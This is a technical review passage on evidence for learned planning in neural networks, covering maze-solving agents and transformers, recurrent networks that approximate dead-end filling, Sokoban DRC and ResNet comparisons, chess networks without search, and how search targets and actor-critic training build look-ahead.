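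Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied mainly the network with $n = 5$. They collected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was larger:

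| Distance | Accuracy if the regression leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to the cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Decision square to the cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

An agent that worked out the length of each route would ignore the straight-line distance to the cheese, because it can't walk through walls. This distance does affect the agent's behavior, which suggests a heuristic in which nearby cheese attracts the agent. However, the effect is small and varies between networks. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, and a longer straight line made cheese-seeking less likely in nine of them, had no effect in three and made it more likely in one. A longer walk made it less likely in all 13. These agents therefore seem to have some information about the length of the route, which a purely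 visual attraction to cheese would not explain.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network are active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the location they encode.

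Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for each step on the direct route to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

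These edits are good evidence that the network represents a goal, but they don't show how it finds a way there. The 11 channels hold a location rather than a sequence of moves, so later layers must combine that location with the layout of the walls to choose a step. They could trace a route or apply many learned rules about corridors and corners. The agent was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual path to the corner. A general route planner should manage those squares too, although an incomplete edit could also explain the difficulty.

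A direct test for planning would follow the Sokoban studies and probe for the squares the agent will step on later, then edit part of that route. Mini and colleagues didn't do this. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found features for walls and pathways in a maze-trained network, but these describe the maze, not the agent's future moves. The cheese-seeking networks may plan, but so far there is evidence only that they have a goal and use some heuristics.

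Mini and colleagues examined finished networks, so their results don't show when the cheese channels formed. Work on Heist, a related game in which an agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order and then a gem, provides slightly more evidence about training. Researchers trained a five-layer network on it for about 800 million steps and saved 60 evenly spaced checkpoints. In the network they studied most closely, strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and these activations rose towards zero as it collected each object. The same pattern appeared at other checkpoints, but in different channels.

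That result concerns the mechanism's stability, not when it first appeared. It is also a reason to be cautious about tracing the Sokoban agent's path channels back through training. The Heist agent doesn't seem to choose its targets by planning. When the researchers removed the locks and placed every object within reach, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time, out of habit.

### Transformers that read mazes as text

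In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues wrote each maze as a list of connections between neighbouring squares, in random order. They then added the start, the goal and the shortest route, square by square. They trained transformers to predict the next item in these sequences, so the models learned from solved examples and not from reward.

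The researchers concentrated on two networks. One, nicknamed "hallway", has about 1.2 million weights and trained only on corridors without forks. The other, "jirpy", has about 9.6 million and trained on mazes with forks. They tested both on new 6 by 6 mazes with forks:

| Result | Hallway | Jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Route reaches the goal | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Route never passes through a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
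| Route is exactly right | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| First step from the start is right | 67.2% | 86.7% |
| A randomly chosen later step is right | 92.2% | 99.2% |

Reaching the goal is a poor measure here, because the networks sometimes write routes that go through walls. Comparing the first step with later ones is more useful. After the first step, the next square is often the only open neighbour that the route hasn't used yet. An attention head in the hallway network provides much of the information needed to find that square, by attending mainly to squares one open step from the current one. The first step is harder, because the network has to choose a direction before it has written any of the route. Jirpy's score suggests that it uses some information about where the branches lead, but moving roughly towards the goal would also often be right in such a small maze.

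Ivanitskiy and colleagues then looked inside the networks for a map of the maze. For each square, they trained four linear probes, one per side, to predict whether that side had a wall. All the probes read the activations at a single item, the marker after which the network starts writing the route. In jirpy, the probes were most accurate at the second layer, where they could reconstruct nearly the whole maze.

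Even a poor map can score fairly high on this test. A 6 by 6 maze has 144 sides to predict, counting shared sides twice. The 24 on the outer boundary are always walls. If the maze is fully connected and has no loops, 70 of the other 120 are open. Probes that always predicted a wall on the boundary and an opening everywhere else would therefore be right about 65% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 90% for the best networks, which is well above this baseline, but a score of 70% would show very little.

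### When the map forms

To find out when the map forms, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained probes on each layer of both networks at successive checkpoints and plotted their accuracy alongside the network's performance on mazes. In jirpy, the map became readable fastest when performance improved most sharply. The hallway network never formed a clear map.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the rise as similar to grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples improves abruptly during training. In the best-known cases, this happens long after the network has fitted its training examples. The researchers report a sharp rise that coincides with the appearance of the map, but they don't report such a delay.

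They call the link between the map and performance "suggestive but incomplete", which seems right. As in Sokoban, two abilities that improve together need not depend on each other. The hallway network is a weak comparison because it differs from jirpy in size, depth and training mazes. A network also has little need to store a whole map when the maze is a corridor without forks.

Some of the other networks that the researchers trained solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read, although the very best networks had one. Good performance therefore doesn't require a map, unless the probes missed maps that were stored in another form.

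Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether such maps affect the route. They trained larger transformers, with about 19 million weights, and studied two that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their test mazes. Some attention heads in the first layer combine the two squares of each connection and store the result at the semicolon after them. To find a feature for each connection, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features.

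They then switched these features on or off and checked whether the transformer wrote the route for the altered maze. It often did, so the map helps determine the route. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. In one of the two transformers, every attempt to remove a connection failed because the test mazes had to include an extra connection, which made their descriptions too long for the network to handle.

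That transformer also used two features for each connection, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to edit maps using linear probes failed because an edit along the probe's direction would also disturb the shared feature.

The network could use the map without planning, by checking at each step which neighbouring squares are open. These edits could test for look-ahead if researchers sorted them by distance from the start. For example, adding a connection ten squares away might make the other branch at the first fork the right one. If the transformer then changed its first step, it must have used information about a later part of the route. Spies and colleagues report only overall success rates for finished networks, so we can't tell when during training the networks began to use the map or, if they do, to look ahead.

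### Filling dead ends

The third kind of network uses something closer to a complete algorithm. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* describes a recurrent network that seems to use dead-end filling, an old method for solving mazes by eliminating squares that can't be on the route. In each round, the solver fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour left, except the start and the goal.

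If $A_t$ is the set of squares still open after $t$ rounds, $s$ is the start and $g$ is the goal, then

$$A_{t+1} = \{x \in A_t : x = s,\ \text{or } x = g,\ \text{or } x \text{ has at least two neighbours in } A_t\}.$$

In the invented maze below, S is the start, G is the goal, and each number gives the round in which a square is filled:

```
#########
#S......#
###6###.#
#345#...#
#2###.###
#1#G..21#
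#########
```

After six rounds, only the route is left. The rule never removes a square on the route, because the squares before and after it are open neighbours. Every other square is on a side branch, which the rule removes starting from its dead end. This works in any connected maze without loops, and the number of rounds depends on the length of the longest side branch.

The rule is local, because whether to fill a square depends only on the state of that square and its neighbours. A small convolutional filter can check these across the whole maze at once. A recurrent network that learns the rule on small mazes can therefore solve larger ones by applying it more times. It doesn't need to represent an agent moving through the maze, or to generate and compare candidate routes.

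Loops defeat the method. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the rule leaves the whole loop in place.

### Small mazes in training, large ones in the test

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 pixels. The networks learned to mark every pixel on the route in a picture of the maze. They applied the same block of layers repeatedly, so the researchers could add more repetitions after training. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes of 13 by 13 pixels, and more than 70% when given five extra repetitions.

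In one example, the output after four repetitions still showed two routes leaving the same square. After seven, it showed only the correct one, but after nine, a few pixels were wrong again. This kind of deterioration limited how much larger the mazes could be.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes to prevent it. They fed the picture of the maze back in at every repetition, so the network could not lose it. They also ran the network for a random number of repetitions during training, then trained it to improve on whatever state it had reached. This discourages the network from learning steps that work only at a particular repetition. Networks with both changes, trained on 9 by 9 mazes, solved 97% of 59 by 59 mazes and 74% of 201 by 201 mazes. Networks with only the first change solved 83% of the 59 by 59 mazes, and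 those without it solved essentially none.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at FAR AI that led to its Sokoban research, describes how such a network uses the extra repetitions. The researcher trained Bansal and colleagues' design on 9 by 9 mazes, then plotted its output at each repetition on a 33 by 33 maze. Negative values seemed to start at dead ends and spread back along the corridors, while positive values spread from the start and the goal. At a junction, the spreading paused until only one branch remained undecided. Negative activations in the Sokoban network also travel back along a blocked route, although that network has to plan pushes that change the board.

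Different algorithms can produce similar pictures, so Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They compared the output of Bansal and colleagues' network with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops. The outputs matched in 98.8% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. These shared errors are the strongest evidence that the network learned a similar algorithm, because any correct algorithm would agree with dead-end filling on mazes without loops.

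But the network doesn't implement dead-end filling exactly. In its training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several open neighbours, its accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved all of them. The drop may occur because positive values spread from the start into wrong branches as well as the right one, but this is only a guess, since the errors follow no clear pattern.

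Bansal and colleagues let the network work on one maze for 50 repetitions, then switched the picture to another maze without clearing its memory. The network recovered and solved the new maze. The simple rule above couldn't do this, because a filled square stays filled and a wrongly blocked route could never reopen. The evidence therefore supports "approximately dead-end filling" at most, and Knutson and colleagues kept the substance of that wording in the version they published in 2026.

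Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. The network produces a full route, but only because it was trained to output one. It does not choose moves in a game, and there is no evidence that it evaluates alternative plans. FAR AI's post describes it as technically a learned optimiser, since it can connect any two points, but too limited for studying it to reveal much about more capable ones.

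### How the training mazes shape the algorithm

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes in which each wall between neighbouring squares had a small chance of being opened. Raising that chance from 0 to 1% made accuracy jump across their test mazes. They suggest that the network may have switched to a different class of algorithm, one that can handle loops.

A 9 by 9 picture represents a 5 by 5 grid of squares, which has 16 internal walls when the maze has no loops. Opening each wall with a probability of only 1% therefore puts at least one loop in about 15% of the training mazes ($1 - 0.99^{16}$). A network that always left loops in its output would get a noticeable share of its training examples wrong.

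The new networks were more accurate overall but generalised less well to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any known algorithm. Two different recurrent designs generalised almost equally well when trained on the same mazes, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the design. *DART* (2026) also leaves the recurrent architecture unchanged and tries to improve generalisation through training. It attributes much of the difficulty to the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

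The jump at 1% compares separately trained networks, so it says nothing about how quickly any one of them changed during training.

Bansal and colleagues tested only one checkpoint from each run, the one that scored best on held-out training mazes. A full record of those scores would still not show when the network learned a method that works on larger mazes. In one variant of their training, networks scored above 99% on the training mazes and 93.8% on 33 by 33 mazes, but solved none of the 59 by 59 mazes.

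To find out when the algorithm emerges during training, researchers would need to run each checkpoint on large mazes with plenty of repetitions. They should also include mazes with loops and record how often the network makes the same errors as dead-end filling. If this rate rises before the network can solve large mazes, the network has probably learned the local rule but can't yet apply it reliably hundreds of times.

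## How size, depth and recurrence affect learned planning

Recurrent maze solvers can handle larger mazes by applying the same layers more times. Researchers have also trained several kinds of network, with and without this reuse, on the same Sokoban levels, so readers can compare what size, depth and memory each contribute.

### A smaller network that learns faster

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their memoryless ResNet with the same settings as their DRC(3,3). Both trained only on unfiltered levels:

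| Environment steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The ResNet plays worse than the DRC, although it has 3.07 million weights and the DRC has 1.29 million. These totals are a poor guide to how much of each network is available for planning. The published layer sizes imply that 64% of the DRC's weights connect its final memory to the output layers. Its three recurrent layers have only about 446,000 weights, while the ResNet's convolutions have about 1.43 million.

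Much of the DRC's advantage is that it learns faster. It solves 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 100 million steps, and the ResNet needs ten times as many steps to match that. At those two points, they solve similar shares of the medium levels (47.9% and 50.0%). Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same tendency across other checkpoints. The DRC may also have a modest advantage on harder levels that speed doesn't explain. When each network solves 97.9% of unfiltered levels, the DRC solves 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%.

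Recurrence alone doesn't produce this advantage. Guez and colleagues compared a DRC(3,3) with an LSTM. The LSTM also had three layers and three ticks, and a similar number of weights, but its memory wasn't laid out like the board. After a billion steps, the DRC solved 99% of unfiltered levels and the LSTM 74%. A ResNet reached 96%, and I2A, an agent with a built-in procedure for imagining future moves, reached 84%.

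High scores on unfiltered levels are weak evidence of planning in any of these networks. The network Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels solved most easy levels, even though it made only one pass through a single recurrent layer per move and had no memory of earlier moves.

### How far a route can grow before a move

A DRC(D,N) runs $D \times N$ recurrent layers in sequence for each move. Suppose that each pass through a layer can extend a route by one square. If every layer extends its own copy of the route, the route grows by $N$ squares per move. If each layer extends what the previous layer passed to it, the route can grow by $DN$ squares. A route of $L$ squares that grows from both ends at a rate of $r$ squares per move therefore takes

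$$m = \left\lceil \frac{L}{2r} \right\rceil, \qquad N \leq r \leq DN,$$

moves to complete. For a route of 20 squares, this gives:

| Network | Layers in sequence per move | Growth from each end per move | Moves to complete the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 square | 10 |
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | 3 to 9 squares | 2 to 4 |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | 9 squares | 2 |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 to 9 squares | 2 to 10 |
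| ResNet with 9 blocks | 27 | 27 squares or more | 1 |

These figures describe what the architecture allows. The trained DRC(3,3) is slower, at about two squares per move from each end.

The ResNet has 27 convolutions in sequence, three in each of its nine blocks. Its 4 by 4 filters also cover slightly more of the board than the DRC's 3 by 3 filters. Information can therefore easily cross a 10 by 10 board before the ResNet chooses a move, so a lack of depth doesn't explain its lower scores.

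A more likely explanation is that the ResNet has to learn to extend a route separately at each layer, because every convolution has its own weights. The DRC(3,3) can learn this once per layer and reuse it at every tick. It can also continue an unfinished plan after moving, whereas the ResNet starts again from the board at each move. Over a 30-move solution, the DRC(3,3) performs 270 recurrent layer updates in sequence.

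Researchers could separate the benefits of reusing weights from those of memory by training a DRC(3,3) whose memory they wipe between moves. It would have the same number of weights and the same depth per move as the ordinary DRC(3,3), but it couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. If it learned almost as fast, reusing weights would matter more than memory.

### More layers or more ticks

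DRC(1,1) can plan to some extent with a single recurrent layer. It benefits from thinking steps and sometimes paces, and its plans improve during a pause. A probe for the direction of box pushes reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. It predicted pushes in the near future well, but was worse than the DRC(3,3) probe at predicting later ones.

More thinking time doesn't seem to help this network plan further ahead. For the DRC(3,3), levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no such tendency for this network. The extra time mainly seems to make it place the first boxes less hastily.

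One reason may be a shortage of channels. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 38 path channels in the DRC(3,3), but a one-layer DRC has only 32 channels in total, so it would have to combine several directions in one channel or do without some of the long-term channels.

Bush and colleagues tested two networks that run nine layers per move, like the DRC(3,3), but arrange them differently. DRC(1,9) applies one layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) applies nine different layers once. They trained each for 100 million steps:

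| Network | Unseen levels solved | Gain on medium levels from five thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 0.8 points |
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5.3 points |

The gain for DRC(1,9) may be due to chance. If Bush and colleagues used 1,000 medium levels, as they did in their other tests, its 0.8-point gain is eight levels. Thinking steps changed the outcome on about 9% of medium levels for DRC(3,3). If thinking steps changed as many outcomes for DRC(1,9), chance alone would typically produce a net gain or loss of about ten levels. The gain for DRC(9,1) would be 53 levels, which is much too large to be due to chance.

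DRC(1,9) updates its single layer nine times before its first move, while DRC(9,1) updates each of its nine layers once. Bush and colleagues observed that DRC(9,1) takes more moves to arrive at a plan, so a pause before acting should help it more. That larger benefit doesn't imply that DRC(9,1) relies more on planning. Probes also decoded plans from DRC(1,9), and editing those plans could steer the agent.

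Guez and colleagues trained both DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) directly on medium levels. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first, but after a billion steps it solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Its nine layers have separate weights, which probably take longer to train but can eventually do more. When they compared several arrangements on unfiltered levels, stacking different layers worked better than repeating a single one.

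### Plans in networks without memory

ResNets can also form plans, but they do so within a single forward pass. In the 24-block ResNet that Bush and colleagues probed, the agent's decoded path improved until about the sixteenth block, while the box routes stopped improving about six blocks earlier. In one level, the early blocks planned routes for two boxes to the same target, and later blocks rerouted one of them. The DRC makes similar corrections over successive ticks.

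In two of four example levels, this ResNet had a correct plan for the boxes by its tenth block. A ResNet that reaches its output with a faulty plan can't keep working on that plan during the next move and has to compute a new one from scratch.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this limitation in their own ResNet. A probe that read all its blocks predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, including many pushes 50 moves ahead. But unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's plan did not improve over successive moves.

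### Unequal training and different probes

The experiments differ in several ways, so it is risky to rank these networks by how well they plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five copies of each architecture but took the figures in the learning table from one selected copy of each. Bush and colleagues report results for a single copy of each variant. A difference of a few points between architectures could therefore be due to variation between training runs.

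Bush and colleagues trained DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) for 100 million steps and the ResNet for 250 million, while Taufeeque and colleagues trained their networks for 2 billion. DRC(9,1) learns slowly at first, so stopping early puts it at a disadvantage. The learning rate also falls towards zero over a run, so a network that finishes training at 100 million steps isn't equivalent to a 100-million-step checkpoint from a longer run.

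Taufeeque and colleagues tuned their settings on the ResNet and DRC(3,3), but not on DRC(1,1). Their learning curves for the two tuned networks are compatible with those of Guez and colleagues, but their curve for DRC(1,1) isn't. Some of DRC(1,1)'s weakness may therefore come from how they trained it rather than from its size.

Probe scores are also hard to compare. The ResNet's probe scored 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC(3,3), but it uses 1,024 numbers per square, while the DRC's uses 192. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the DRC's probe on hard levels but trained the ResNet's on medium ones.

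The medium set may be biased against networks without memory, including the ResNet, because it consists of levels that another such network failed. This bias is probably small, since the ResNet and the DRC solved similar shares of medium levels when they performed equally well on unfiltered levels.

### Larger levels and more boxes

A network that has learned a general way to plan should also work on levels unlike those it was trained on. Guez and colleagues trained DRCs on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, the solve rate fell by 3.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5 for DRC(1,1).

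The larger network also memorised less. When Guez and colleagues used only 10,000 different training levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels, compared with 33.5 points worse for DRC(1,1). This fits the idea that more layers help a network learn a general procedure, although better heuristics would also transfer to new levels.

The DRC's recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but its output stage accepts only 10 by 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes that read the next move at every square, then combined their outputs into one choice. They did not retrain the recurrent layers. On medium levels, the new output stage had an accuracy of 77.9% at predicting the original network's move. They then tested it on older puzzle collections:

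| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

In some collections, the largest solved levels had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as the training levels. What the recurrent layers learned therefore works well outside the training conditions. Larger puzzles often have more boxes and harder solutions, so the falling solve rate doesn't measure the effect of size alone. These figures may also understate how well the recurrent layers plan, because the new output stage makes its own mistakes.

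Taufeeque and colleagues tested length more directly with levels in which the agent has to push boxes through a series of zig-zag lanes. The route is long but simple. The DRC(3,3) solved every level up to 15 by 15 and none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find a path through the rest.

The DRC's limit is more likely to come from long routes fading than from slow planning, since strengthening the network's memory raised the limit and more thinking steps did not help. Recurrence lets a network keep extending a plan, but the network must also retain that plan.

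### A moving target in Mini PacMan

Almost all the evidence on DRCs comes from Sokoban, where nothing moves unless the agent does. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. After eating a power pill, the agent can eat the ghosts for a short time.

Probing for the agent's whole future path worked in Sokoban but revealed little here. After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues found that they could instead predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 moves. The decoded paths were mostly connected, and many led to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. The agent often changed large parts of its path and seemed to consider several paths at once.

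A shorter horizon makes sense when ghosts can block a route at any time. But Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They chose the 16-move label after trying others and didn't edit the decoded paths to see whether the agent would follow the changes.

DRCs also learned Mini PacMan faster than ResNets in experiments by Guez and colleagues. In Boxworld, where the agent must collect keys in the right order, their DRC solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps and their best ResNet solved about 50%. DRCs therefore learn faster than ResNets in some games besides Sokoban, but nobody has shown that planning explains the advantage in these games.

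### Size and strength in chess without search

Chess networks cover a much wider range of sizes, although researchers have mostly compared how well they play rather than how they choose moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained three transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluations. Each network scores all the legal moves and plays the best one, without search:

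| Weights | Elo in a tournament between engines | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |

When Ruoss and colleagues made their chess network 15 times as large, it gained 234 Elo points. Doubling the larger network added another 40. Size helped only with enough data. Networks with 7 million or more weights began to overfit when the team trained them on just 10,000 games.

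Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They suggest that deeper networks have more room for step-by-step computation such as search. The results fit that idea up to about 16 layers, but they would also fit a network that combines simple patterns into more complicated ones. The drop from 2 layers to 4 also suggests that individual training runs can give odd results.

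A better architecture can substitute for a good deal of extra size. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compares three ways for a transformer to represent the relative positions of squares. In a network with 6 million weights, the best method predicted the training moves 1.83 percentage points more accurately than the worst. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that doubling the network's size would add about 1.5 points. Their largest network, with 243 million weights, was slightly stronger than the 270-million-weight network of Ruoss and colleagues and used about a thirtieth of the computation.

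None of these ratings measures how far ahead a network looks. By Monroe and Chalmers' figures, their 6-million-weight network was about 100 Elo points stronger than the smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues, but it solved 65.3% of puzzles, compared with 85.5% for the other. This may be partly because it picked its move in a single pass, while the other network scored each legal move separately. AlphaZero showed a similar gap in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, solving 56.1% of puzzles when its policy chose the move and 82.0% when its value output was used to score the position after every legal move. Much of a network's tactical skill can therefore depend on how researchers use its outputs.

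External search makes an even larger difference. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network with 6.3 million weights that scored 1,658 Elo by itself and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

Training can also improve tactics while making overall play worse. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a strong Leela network further on puzzles alone. It improved more at tactics than any other version they tested but lost roughly 260 Elo points. They also note that ratings depend heavily on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network is rated 2895 from online blitz games against humans but 2299 from the tournament between engines.

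Playing strength and look-ahead don't rise together across Leela's layers either. Jenner and colleagues found strong signs of look-ahead in one of the middle layers, but the truncated networks that Sandmann and colleagues tested gained little strength over those layers.

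## Learning look-ahead from search results and from reward alone

Leela and the DRC differ in training signal as well as architecture. Leela learned from the results of a search, but the DRC is not paired with a search program, so any ability it has to look ahead must come from the rewards for its own moves.

### From a search result to a training target

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the training method that AlphaZero uses and Leela follows. For each position, the network outputs a policy $p$ and a value $v$. Before every move of a training game, MCTS runs many simulations, each following one line of play. The search favours moves that have high probability under $p$, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates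 it, and the search uses that value to update the average for each move along the line.

The share of simulations that started with each move becomes the search's move distribution, $\pi$. The search uses it to choose the move, and the game eventually ends with a result $z$ of +1, 0 or −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

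The squared difference pulls the value towards the game's result. The middle term is smallest when the policy matches the search's distribution, and the last term keeps the weights small.

The knight sacrifice described earlier shows how a tactic gets into $\pi$. White's knight gives check on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook gives checkmate from h4. Suppose the network dislikes giving up the knight but already ranks the rook move first once the file is open. With invented values, the simulations that start with the sacrifice go like this:

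| Visit to the sacrifice | New position reached | Its value for White | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the knight move | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 2 | After the pawn captures | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 3 | Checkmate | +1 | +0.27 |
| 10 | Checkmate again | +1 | +0.78 |

If a quiet alternative averages +0.2, the sacrifice overtakes it on the third visit and gets most of the remaining simulations. The value of +1 for checkmate comes from the rules of chess, so the search can find the tactic even though the network misjudged both earlier positions.

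Training then moves the policy towards the search's distribution. The loss changes with each move's score (before the network converts scores to probabilities) at a rate of $p_a - \pi_a$, so the training algorithm pushes the scores in the opposite direction:

| Move | Network's policy | Search's distribution | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice | 10% | 80% | +0.70 |
| Quiet move | 60% | 15% | −0.45 |
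| All others | 30% | 5% | −0.25 |

The target contains the answer but not the reason for it, which involves the rook and h4. If a piece on h6 blocked the file, the search would produce a different target, so over many such positions the network has to learn which sacrifices work. It could do this by representing the rook's later move or by learning a large collection of patterns.

### How foresight builds up

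The updated network plays the next training games. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), search improves the training targets, and training improves later searches.

Once the network recognises the knight sacrifice by itself, a search that starts two moves earlier no longer has to reach checkmate. It only has to reach the position where the sacrifice is available, because the network now rates that position highly. As a crude model, suppose the network alone can handle tactics up to $d$ moves long and the search adds another $r$. The targets then cover tactics of up to $d + r$ moves. If the network absorbs a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference, then after one round

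$$d_{\text{new}} = d + \alpha r .$$

The search also gets deeper as the policy improves. A search of 800 positions reaches about two moves ahead if it has to consider 30 moves in each position ($\log 800 / \log 30 \approx 2.0$), and about six if a better policy narrows the choice to three.

The loop also works without MCTS. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), a variant of A* uses learned values to solve training puzzles, and its solutions improve those values. Each solution's return is a lower bound on the best achievable return, and this bound keeps the learned values from falling below what the search has already achieved.

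A single forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation, so $\alpha$ must eventually fall. The strength a network loses without its search roughly measures what it hasn't absorbed from that search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero scored 2470 Elo with 400 simulations per move and 1777 with its policy alone. Leela scored 2858 with search and 2292 without it.

### How much the targets need a deep search

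Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the different uses of search in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. They trained versions that used a full search only to compute the policy targets, only to choose moves during training, or for both. Where a version didn't use the full search for its targets, it looked just one step ahead. On this scale, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 that of the complete system:

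| Use of full search | Sokoban | Go on a 9 by 9 board |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training moves only | 0 | 34.5 |
| Computing targets only | 69.4 | 48.8 |
| Both | 88.1 | 55.5 |
| Both, and also when tested | 100 | 100 |

Search targets made a large difference in Sokoban. The version trained with both uses of search solved 85% of levels when it played without search, compared with 97% for the complete system. In Go, the network's performance fell much more when the researchers removed search.

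Hamrick and colleagues still got reasonable results in both games when they limited the search that produces the targets to two steps, although deeper searches did better. This would be expected if the network learns to look further ahead over many rounds of search and training. But they measured rewards, not what the networks represented, so a strong policy trained on two-step searches may not look more than two steps ahead.

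The loop can also fail when the search relies on inaccurate value estimates from the network. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents a breadth-first search, which tries every move without consulting the policy. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator of the game. They suggest that the network's value estimates are unreliable for moves the agent rarely plays, and that a search that ignores the policy evaluates many of those moves.

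MuZero scores 0 in Sokoban when its training targets come from looking only one step ahead. An agent can still learn the game without search targets, as the DRC does with a different training method.

### How reward reaches an early move

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with an actor-critic method, as did Taufeeque and colleagues. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value output, $V$, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. After a move, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

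$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Training makes the move more likely in similar situations if this advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full algorithm also uses rewards from several later steps and corrects for learning from moves played by a slightly older copy of the network.

The critic lets earlier moves get credit for later rewards. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.97, a position one push from completion is worth 10.9 points, which is 10 for finishing the level plus 1 for the last box, minus the penalty. Once the critic has learned this, a move that leads to such a position gets credit immediately, although the move itself earns no reward. The position one move earlier is worth about 10.5, and the one before that about 10.1. Because the network is recurrent, the algorithm can also adjust the earlier computations in the network's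 memory that contributed to a later move.

In the small corridor level introduced earlier, the greedy push earns a point at once but leaves the level unsolvable. With a time limit of 105 steps, its discounted return is about −2.2, compared with about 6.3 for the seventeen-move solution. If the critic's value estimate for the starting position is 2, the solution has an advantage of about +4.3 over the whole attempt, and the greedy push, despite its immediate reward, has an advantage of about −4.2.

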